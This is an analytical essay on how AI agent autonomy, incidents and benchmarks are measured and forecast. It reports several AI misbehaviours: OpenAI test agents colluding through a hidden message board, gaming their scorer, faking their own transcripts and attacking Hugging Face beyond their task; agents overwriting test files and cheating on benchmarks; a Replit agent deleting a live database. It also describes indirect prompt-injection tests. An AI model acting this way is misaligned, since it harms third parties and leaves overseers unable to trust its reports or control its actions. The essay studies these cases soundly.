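On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as driven "end to end" by an autonomous agent system. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was responsible or who was behind it. The label "autonomous" rested on the speed and number of actions, much like Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002. That group's operators approved each escalation, but its victims' server logs would probably have looked just as automated.

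Hugging Face turned out to be right. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off. The company then gave access to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

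OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation on a hacking exercise. Many of the exercises were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared software store, and they began looking for ways to cheat the automated scoring. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, although OpenAI first said they were looking for the test solutions.

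Wijk and colleagues could determine whether the agents had acted autonomously because they read the agents' instructions. These allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness against its own practice target. Agents joined the attack on Hugging Face although they recognised that it was outside their task. The orders they took came from other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

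The investigators' first sets of transcripts, about 285 in all, covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. After OpenAI supplied a larger set, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. At least 96 agents had faked small parts of their own transcripts. There was far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part, to classify it. The figure of 700 comes from those classifications. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact the report, although the investigators say they disclose any redaction that mattered to their conclusions. The true number of attackers could well differ somewhat from 700, but an error in that count would not mean that a human was in charge.

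### One incident or seven hundred?

The AI Incident Database records the break-in as one incident with 12 reports and tags it "AI agent systems". The OECD's automated monitor has at least two entries for it. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (OECD, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and attributes it to a single agent. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (OECD, 2026) dates it to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. An analyst who relied on these dates would count two break-ins at Hugging Face by two rogue systems.

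Counting 700 incidents, one for each agent, would be worse, because the agents did not act independently. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Most were also copies of the same model. One agent's behavior is strong evidence of how another would behave in the same situation, but only weak evidence about agents that never found the board.

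Suppose a company runs ten tests with 30,000 agents each, and in one of them 700 agents attack somebody. A rate of one attack in ten tests describes the danger much better than a rate per agent. The rate per agent is 700 in 300,000, or 0.23%, which predicts about 70 attackers in every test, although nine of the tests had none. The rate per test leaves out how large the attack was, so a database could record the attack as one event, with separate fields for the number of agents and the number of victims.

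The start and end of this event are also hard to define, so an editor could count it as one incident or half a dozen. Agents in training had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and one gained administrator access to the shared store on 26 June. OpenAI wiped the store on 6 July and approved a restart the next day. A new message board was in place by 8 July. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI also found that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

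How incidents are counted affects comparisons between companies. The AI Incident Database gives separate numbers to incidents from Anthropic's evaluations, including one in which a single model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and compromised a real company's application. A count of incidents would give Anthropic's several cases more weight than the OpenAI attack, which had 700 participants.

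### What it takes to settle the question

| Case | Best evidence about autonomy | When it became public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | One company's unpublished usage records | Estimate about two months after detection | Humans approved key steps; the percentage is untested |
| Ransomware | None for individual attacks | Never | Paper withdrawn; true share unknown |
| MJ Rathbun | Public activity and an anonymous statement | About a week after the post | Probably undirected |
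| Moltbook | Owner records and posting rhythm | Within weeks | A mixture, in disputed proportions |
| Hugging Face | Agents' instructions, actions and reasoning | About six weeks after the attack | No human directed it |

Speed, long hours and regular timing are the easiest evidence to get, because a victim or bystander can collect them. They show that software did the work, but not whether the agent chose its own course, had an operator approve each important step, or was told to attack. To determine that, an investigator needs the agent's instructions and every later message from a human.

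Operators can say how much they directed an agent, but they may have reasons to understate or overstate it. Someone whose agent has defamed a stranger has reason to deny ordering it, while someone promoting an agent network has reason to claim that its most striking posts were spontaneous. An operator's account is much stronger evidence when the operator hands over the message history and the model's provider confirms it. In the Hugging Face case, the provider and the operator were the same company, which made complete records possible but left one interested party in control of them.

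Good evidence also tends to arrive after the databases have stopped collecting information about an incident. The investigation that established what happened at Hugging Face came out 44 days after the attack ended. The OECD monitor's four-day window had closed by then, so the monitor's entries still describe a single agent.

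## What benchmarks with "agent" in the name measure

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill. Their scores would have shown how many exercises they solved, but not that about 700 of them had attacked another company. Tests like this, called benchmarks, give many AI systems the same tasks and score the results. Forecasters like them because the scores don't depend on how vendors or journalists describe the systems. But a benchmark's name can still suggest that it measures something its tasks don't test.

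A test has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. A spelling test labeled as an intelligence test lacks construct validity, no matter how carefully the examiner marks it.

### Success, difficulty and freedom

An "agent benchmark" could measure at least three things. Suppose a tester asks several AI systems to get a boiler repaired. Task success is the share of attempts that end with a suitable engineer booked. Task length is how big a job a system can manage, from finding a phone number to replacing the heating system, and researchers usually express it as the time a person would need. Freedom is what the system may do without asking, such as paying the deposit. Only freedom measures autonomy, while success and length measure capability.

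Running time is another separate measure, because a faster model can finish sooner with no change in supervision. A benchmark's name may not show which of these it measures. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a benchmark called "Agents' Last Exam" among its evidence on computer use, but readers can't tell from the name whether anyone supervised the agents.

Lassiter and Bent observe that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. They think evaluators should also measure how much involvement an agent requires from its user. Their survey includes a suitable measure, the human intervention rate, but lists it under safety. One version is the share of tasks in which a supervisor had to approve, undo or correct something, and another is the number of interventions per step. An agent that asks for approval once in every 20-step job has an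 intervention rate of 100% by task but 5% by step.

### Scoring the code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for scoring agents from the code that connects a language model to its tools, without giving them tasks. The method rates five attributes at three levels each. Two attributes concern the impact an agent could have, and three concern oversight. Three researchers tried it on ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for making agents.

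| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing | Open internet and the computer it runs on | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | No set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
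| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Two of the applications, GPT-Academic and Letta, got the top score for actions, environment and orchestration, but GPT-Academic always consulted its user and Letta never did. A capability benchmark could easily miss that difference, and it may be the one that matters most if something goes wrong.

The raters agreed least about actions, partly because developers can add tools that don't appear in the framework's code. Cihon and colleagues also leave open how to rank an agent that seeks approval after several searches relative to one that seeks it after every mouse click. Some of the ten applications are platforms on which users build agents with very different settings, so one score can't describe every agent built on a platform.

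Code inspection also doesn't measure whether an agent works. Odin, the Air AI product that allegedly couldn't place phone calls, might have scored very well. That is a reason to use code inspection alongside capability tests, though it does keep autonomy separate from capability. Its main practical limit is that outsiders can't inspect the code of most commercial products.

### A passing mark for doing nothing

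Agent benchmarks can also fail to measure capability. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring counts a task as solved only if the agent solved it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported their results.

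The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow to be changed. The agent should recognise this and refuse. But for these tasks the scoring only checked that the booking records hadn't changed, so an agent that returned empty replies passed all of them and scored 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 35%. In principle, all of its passes could have come from the impossible tasks, which it would have passed by doing nothing.

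| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests change the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
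| WebArena (using websites) | Irrelevant text and some empty replies pass | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome browser tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting security flaws) | Writing an attack command counts as carrying it out | 32.5% too high |

These sizes apply to particular versions of the tests in 2025 and are a poor guide to how today's models perform. Most of the errors inflated agents' scores, but OSWorld's lowered them because 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks had broken when websites changed. Even a small error can change a ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in which wrong solutions could pass 5.2% of the tasks. Correcting for this type of error showed that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places were wrong.

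Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench. One of its attacks tells a database to pause and infers secrets from the delay, but the scoring only checked a log for the pause command. They fixed this. They also closed a shortcut that let agents reach a forbidden server from inside the test network, which cut success rates by another 10%. OSWorld has since reached version 2.0, which OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, but its websites may still change. Anyone who quotes a score from one of these benchmarks should give the version and check whether it still had the flaw.

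A benchmark that met all of the checklist's conditions for tasks and outcomes would give a forecaster a better measure of capability, but not of autonomy, because none of those conditions concerns how much supervision an agent has. The checklist isn't presented as a measure of autonomy, so this omission isn't a fault.

### Attacks but no accidents

InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads (indirect prompt injection). For example, a dishonest heating engineer could put invisible text on a website telling any visiting agent to forward the householder's card details. The benchmark's 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools that a user might ask the agent to use with each of 62 attacks.

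Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with their Agent Incident Registry, which sorts incidents by 12 kinds of system, or "surfaces". InjecAgent's cases correspond to only three: 434 to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. Each tool has 62 cases, so these counts reflect how many tools were chosen for each surface (seven, seven and three), not how often such attacks happen. No cases correspond to the other nine surfaces, which include groups of agents working together and agents that control a whole computer. Even three is a generous count, because it classifies the cases by what their tools resemble. All 1,054 cases run on the same generic test software, so a literal reading would count only one surface.

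The larger gap is that all 1,054 of InjecAgent's test cases involve an attacker, so an agent could resist every attack and still cause harm without one. The registry has 92 records of failures with no attacker, and 87 of those failures caused actual harm. Some involved vehicles or robots, but among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 34 of the 81 cases of actual harm (42%) also had no attacker. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything.

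InjecAgent specifies "indirect prompt injections" in its title, but its results become misleading when someone else reports them as a general score for agent safety. The similar names of agent benchmarks make this mistake more likely. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, while AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests from their own users. A good score on one of these three benchmarks is weak evidence about the others.

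Kumar and colleagues suggest testing agents without an attacker, using awkward workloads, permissions and recoveries from error. They use the registry to develop their own test scenarios, so they have an interest in finding gaps in other people's tests. They also caution testers against setting priorities by the number of records of each kind, since the registry contains only what somebody chose to publish.

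### Hours of human work

The evaluation group METR publishes what is probably the best-known chart of agents' progress, which it measures by "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which an agent should succeed half the time. Because the unit is hours, the time horizon is easy to mistake for the agent's running time.

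To calculate an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, most of which are in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent's chance of success can still vary widely among tasks of that length. An agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

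METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people. METR says in its FAQ that this is not how long agents can act autonomously. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish four hours of human work in less than one hour. METR also lets every agent work alone until it finishes or reaches a limit. Because all agents have the same freedom in the test, the results can't show which of them have more freedom in use.

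The time horizon can be longer than the time an agent runs unsupervised, or far shorter. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same logic, an agent that answers routine emails unsupervised for a month is doing tasks a few minutes long.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main result as reported by The Information: models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. METR needed them because only a handful of its older tasks took people 16 hours or more, and it had warned in May that measurements above that length were unreliable.

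Completing a work week of checkable programming does not show that an agent can do a week of other work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and it compares the agent with someone new to the project, who is slower than an experienced colleague. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful.

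The 50% threshold is also generous. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentator's guide that lists values from METR's data file, gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about 17 hours at 50% success and about three hours at 80%. Someone deciding which tasks an agent can do unchecked would want the 80% figure, or one for a much higher success rate, which METR can't yet measure accurately.

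A benchmark result can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The cheating itself is probably more useful for judging risk than the time horizon, because it shows what the model does with the freedom it has. OpenAI has built a test that measures this more directly by checking whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

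Outside researchers have found the trend in METR's time horizons more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including uncertainty from failed attempts. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

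Success on benchmarks may also carry over poorly to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real jobs at the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own capability index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that METR's chart implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work. The 26.7 hours is converted from Epoch's index, not measured by METR, so the ratio is uncertain, but the conversion would have to be off by more than a hundredfold to close the gap.

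### Do readers use the name or the tasks?

A benchmark's name usually matters little to specialists if its tasks are public, because they can look up what it measures. Access to the tasks and scoring let Zhu and colleagues show that an empty reply passes τ-bench, and let Kumar and colleagues sort InjecAgent's cases. METR's work is harder to check this way because some of its tasks are private, although it publishes its data and methods.

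Forecasters who know the measure well use its definition. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours of human working time, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March she thought this much too conservative. A work week is about 40 hours, so November's result is close to her 80th percentile, although METR had changed the tasks by then. News reports can also get the definition right. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) states that a time horizon is not continuous running time.

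Others have the definition in front of them and still get it wrong. Metavert's guide correctly describes the unit as hours of human effort, but its opening sentence has METR measuring how long an AI can work "before requiring human intervention". Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*, a chapter of a self-published book, explains that a one-hour task is one a competent person would finish in an hour. In the next paragraph, METR's question has become "How long can the model keep working on its own?", and the book calls the answer autonomy. Donahue (2026) explains the difference properly in the text of a forecast headed *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*

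Five examples are too few to show how common the mistake is, though Newsroom America relays a comment from MIT Technology Review that people often misinterpreted the original chart. The examples do suggest that publishing the definition isn't enough, because readers who see only a headline never reach it, and some writers explain it but return to the everyday meaning of "time" and "autonomous" a few lines later.

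A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. A forecaster who mistook it for unsupervised running time would expect each agent's exposure to grow tenfold as well, even if no user changed an approval setting. The forecast would also start too high. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, while only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

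## How forecasters can correct for inflated labels

Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026. Whoever grades the forecast will have to decide which applications count, and that decision could easily affect the result more than what software companies built this year.

### Forecasts that a name could settle

In the same release, Gartner predicted that most enterprise applications would have a built-in AI assistant by the end of 2025, and warned that people often mistake these assistants for agents. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 applications have an assistant and another 150, or 15%, have a real agent. If sellers relabel 250 of the assistants as agents, 400 applications, or 40%, have something called an agent, and the forecast for agents comes true without any new software.

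The release also words its forecast inconsistently, first as 40% and later as "up to 40%", which 15% would satisfy. Gartner originally forecast that agentic AI would drive about 30% of enterprise application revenue by 2035, then revised the release ten days later to call this a best case. Anyone who plans to grade a forecast should save a copy on the day it appears.

Forecasting platforms publish rules for settling each question, but those rules can depend on labels too. A question copied on the site Mantic was about whether the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, would come true. One prediction was that "stumbling agents" would arrive. The rules accepted news reports, company announcements and industry analysis as evidence, and the explanation for the Yes verdict starts with the launch of OpenAI's Operator. The verdict on agents was probably right, since Shome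 and colleagues watched Operator freeze partway through its tasks. But a launch announcement is poor evidence that a product acts as an agent or that it stumbles.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) had much more detailed rules. A Yes required substantial use of AI, attribution to a state actor, and disruption to critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The rules gave concrete examples of disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million. But credible reporting that called the attack "AI-enabled", "AI-assisted" or something similar was "sufficient" to meet the AI requirement.

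Under those rules, a repeat of NotPetya could have resolved the question as Yes if a security company had wrongly called it AI-powered in a press release. The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper made that mistake about the original 2017 attack, which Western governments attributed to Russia and which disrupted infrastructure in several countries.

The question resolved No, and the final forecast from its 67 forecasters was 4%. That was the probability of a Yes under the rules, which isn't the same as the probability of a disruptive AI attack. Suppose a real AI attack had a 2% chance of happening, and reporters would have recognised the AI's part 90% of the time. Suppose also that a disruptive state attack without AI had a 10% chance of happening, and somebody credible would have called it AI-enabled 20% of the time. The real attack would contribute 1.8 percentage points and the mislabelled one 2, for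 a total of 3.8%, so more than half of the forecast would come from the chance of mislabelling.

### An index of incidents against usage

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: records of generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. Their usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double.

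With 2023 set to 1, incidents reached 3.77 in 2025 and usage reached 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. The researchers removed one series at a time to see whether any single source drove the result, and the 2025 ratio stayed between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level.

This test can't show whether the index measures agents. The lawsuit series includes cases tagged "Agentic AI" and cases tagged "Chatbot", so relabeling a chatbot as an agent would not change the total, but the total isn't a count of agent lawsuits. The usage figures include the AI built into Google's search engine, which Trout and colleagues acknowledge is "arguably not agentic". Trout and colleagues also combine harm that happened with harm that companies prevented, and they describe the incident index's validity as weak.

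A reader who applied the 80% fall in the overall incident rate to agents could get even the direction of change wrong. Suppose there were 1,000 units of AI use and 100 incidents in 2023, and agents accounted for 10 of those units and one incident. Suppose that in 2025 there were 19,000 units and 380 incidents, and agents accounted for 500 units and 100 incidents. The overall rate would have fallen from 10% to 2%, while the rate for agents would have doubled from 10% to 20%.

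The measured trend also depends heavily on the choice of series. Public incidents divided by business spending fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's enforcement actions per ChatGPT message fell by about 12% between 2024 and 2025, the only period the researchers could track.

### Describe the event without the word "agent"

Before correcting a count, a forecaster has to decide what it should measure. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* cites Salesforce's estimate that "AI and agent influence" accounted for $262 billion of online holiday sales in 2025, about 20% of the total. Forrester's *The Race to Agentic Payments in US B2C E-Commerce* defines agentic payments as those an AI agent starts and completes without explicit human intervention, and concludes that they "do not exist yet". Either figure could be right, depending on whether the forecaster wants to count sales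 that AI influenced or payments that agents made on their own.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For the boiler example, a forecaster could ask, "Among households that let an AI system pay tradespeople without approving each payment, how many lose money each year to a payment they did not want?" The answer does not depend on what a company calls its product. The question also defines both the numerator and the denominator of the risk rate, which keeps forecasters from dividing harm to one group by the size of another.

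### Check labelled and unlabelled items

Next, forecasters can draw a random sample of products and find out what each one does. The sample has to include products without the "agent" label, because checking only those sold as agents would miss agents sold as assistants.

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) shows how this can work on a large scale. Researchers used a rule to flag Chinese companies that talked a lot about AI but invested little in it. Six experts, two of them former officers of China's securities regulator, then reviewed 6,000 flagged company-quarters and 2,000 others for comparison. The experts agreed well (kappa = 0.81).

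The researchers also compared their labels with the regulator's records and reported a recall of 91.3% and a precision of 87.6%. The precision figure can't describe the whole dataset, which contains 10,972 positive labels. The regulator had confirmed only 1,247 cases, so at most 11% of the positives could match one. The 87.6% presumably comes from a smaller group. Confirmed violations are also likely to be the most blatant, and therefore easier to find. An audit of agents would have the same weakness if it tested its coders on Nate and Air AI.

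Suppose that 600 of 1,000 surveyed companies say they use AI agents and 400 say they don't. An auditor inspects the software at 200 randomly chosen companies from each group and finds an agent at 150 of those that said yes and 25 of those that said no.

| | Said yes | Said no | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the survey | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share with an agent in the audit | 75% | 12.5% | – |
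| Estimated companies with an agent | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Estimated companies without one | 150 | 350 | 500 |

In the table, 60% of companies claimed to have an AI agent, but the true share is about 50%. Of the 500 companies with an agent, 450 said so, which gives a sensitivity (also called recall) of 90%. Of the 500 without one, 350 correctly said no, which gives a specificity of 70%. The other 150, or 30%, claimed to have one.

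The audit sample has to be scaled up to the whole survey before these rates are calculated, as in the table, because the auditor inspected half of the companies that said no but only a third of those that said yes. Of the 400 inspected companies, 175 had an agent, and 150 of those said yes, so the unscaled sensitivity is 86%. With the unscaled rates, the correction below would put the true share at almost 60%, about the same as the uncorrected share.

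### The Rogan–Gladen formula

An auditor who has inspected companies from the same survey can simply add 450 and 50. The harder problem is to correct another survey that nobody has audited. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

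The observed share is the proportion of companies that say they have an agent, and the true share is the proportion that have one. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula from the two ways in which a yes can arise. Companies with an agent say yes at a rate equal to the sensitivity. Companies without one say yes at a rate of 1 − specificity. So:

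observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Multiplying out the last part and collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) gives the formula. With the audit's numbers, the result is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

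Small differences in specificity can change the estimated true share a lot. Suppose 60% of companies report having an agent and every company with an agent reports one, so sensitivity is 1. If 20% of the companies without an agent also report one, specificity is 0.8 and the true share is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.8, or 50%. If 35.5% of them do, the rate Sinequa's survey implied for companies claiming scaled or mature use, specificity is 0.645 and the true share is 0.245 / 0.645, or 38%.

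The problem is worst when real agents are rare. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) gives the example of an antibody test that finds every true case and wrongly flags 1% of other people. If 1% of the population has the antibodies, almost 2% will test positive. In a survey like DSIT's, where about 1% of businesses reported agentic AI, the entire result could be due to error if 1% of businesses without agents wrongly said yes.

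Multiplying the observed share by the audit's precision, 75%, gives too high an estimate in a population with fewer agents, because precision depends on how common agents are. If only 10% of companies have one and the error rates stay the same, 9% of all companies say yes correctly and 27% say yes wrongly. The observed share is then 36%, and multiplying by 75% gives 27%, nearly three times the true share. The formula gives 0.06 / 0.6, or 10%. It uses sensitivity and specificity, which may carry over to a new group.

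Error rates measured in one group apply to another only if the two groups are similar. Edwards and colleagues regard the lack of suitable error rates as perhaps the largest barrier to using the method. Executives at large software companies probably misreport agents at different rates from owners of small restaurants. If so, the forecaster needs separate error rates for each group and should correct each group's figures before comparing them.

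### Carrying the uncertainty through

In the hypothetical survey of 1,000 companies, the uncorrected 60% has a sampling margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The corrected 50% has a wider margin, between 4 and 5 points, because the auditor inspected only 400 companies, but it is much closer to the truth.

The margin of error can be very wide when the audit is small. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the separate study. An audit of agents could easily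 include too few companies that don't use them if its organisers spent most of their time on companies that obviously do.

A forecaster can calculate such a range with a bootstrap, which involves drawing one random sample from the survey responses and another from the audit, with repeats allowed, and applying the formula to them. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the answers form the range. It covers only chance errors and doesn't account for any bias that would arise if companies with something to hide refused the audit. In the HIV survey, 19 of 244 participants refused the test, and giving more weight to similar people who accepted it barely changed the result. Refusals in an audit of agents would probably be more common and harder to adjust for.

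Forecasters also have to carry uncertainty about harm and exposure through to the final forecast. Mengesha and colleagues did this for their estimates of chatbot conversations about suicide, in which harm grew 1.7-fold and exposure threefold. They let each harm estimate be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew thousands of combinations at random. Only 58.6% of the combinations supported the apparent conclusion that use grew while the harm per conversation fell. Another 9.8% showed growing harm per conversation, and the rest were too close to call.

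### A trend in which both counts are wrong

Suppose an incident database tags 100 incidents as involving agents in one year and 300 the next. Checks show that 90% of the tags were right in the first year but only 60% in the second, because journalists had started calling more chatbots agents. In both years, 75% of real agent incidents received the tag.

Multiplying the number of tagged incidents by precision gives 90 and then 180 correct tags. These cover 75% of real agent incidents, so dividing by 0.75 gives totals of 120 and 240. Real incidents therefore doubled, although the number of tagged incidents tripled.

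Over the same period, the number of deployed systems sold as agents rises from 1,000 to 6,000, while the number of deployed genuine agents, whatever their sellers call them, rises from 500 to 1,500.

| What the forecaster corrects | First year | Second year | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | 300 / 6,000 = 5% | Down by half |
| Incidents only | 120 / 1,000 = 12% | 240 / 6,000 = 4% | Down by two-thirds |
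| Deployments only | 100 / 500 = 20% | 300 / 1,500 = 20% | None |
| Both | 120 / 500 = 24% | 240 / 1,500 = 16% | Down by a third |

Agents became safer in this example, but in the second year they were still more than three times as dangerous as a forecaster would estimate from the labels. Correcting only one count can be worse than correcting neither. A forecaster who corrected the deployment count but trusted the incident tags would conclude that safety had not improved.

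A fairly small audit would be enough to show that the true rate fell. If the checkers examined 50 tagged incidents a year, the 95% range for the true rate would be about 22% to 26% in the first year and 12% to 20% in the second. Uncertainty about recall would widen both ranges, but as long as recall stayed constant, an error in estimating it would move both rates in the same direction.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out in a trend if the method of measurement stays fixed. In this example, the missed incidents cancel out because recall is 75% in both years, but the false tags don't, because precision changed. In practice, the method has changed too, since the AI Incident Database expanded its vocabulary for agents in October 2026. Wang and colleagues' figures for precision and recall come from one search at one time, so they can't show whether either has changed.

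The error grows if the forecaster extends the trend. If tagged incidents tripled again, they would reach 900 in the third year, while real incidents would reach 480 if they doubled again. Both forecasts could come true only if precision fell again, to 40%.

### When nobody has done an audit

Even without an audit, a forecaster can rule out some error rates. The share of all companies that say yes is a weighted average of the rates among companies with and without agents, so it must lie between the two. If 60% say yes overall, and companies with agents are more likely to say yes, then at most 60% of companies without agents say yes. Sinequa's figures implied an error rate of two-thirds for companies claiming any production use. That rate would give a negative true share here, so it can't apply to this survey, even if it looked plausible in Sinequa's.

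The remaining combinations give a range of true shares. Suppose the forecaster believes that between 10% and 40% of companies without an agent say yes, and that between 80% and 100% of those with one do. With the most false claims and no missed agents, the true share is at its lowest, (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 33%. With the fewest false claims and the most missed agents, it is at its highest, (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 71%. The range extends above the observed 60%, so a survey that includes false claims could still understate the share of companies with agents if enough of them fail to report one.

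The range becomes useless as the label loses its meaning. If 90% of companies with an agent say yes and so do 80% of those without, the formula's denominator is only 0.1. An observed share of 85% then implies a true share of 50%, while 86% implies 60%. If both groups say yes equally often, the formula divides by zero, because the answers contain no information about who has an agent. This would happen if every seller used the word for every product, and collecting more survey data would not fix it.

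Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded harm as a lower bound on actual harm. Forecasters can do the same for agents, but only with incidents in which someone has confirmed that an agent was involved, because unchecked tags don't establish a minimum, however many there are. If the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100 and experts can't narrow it, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

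### Indicators that don't depend on the name

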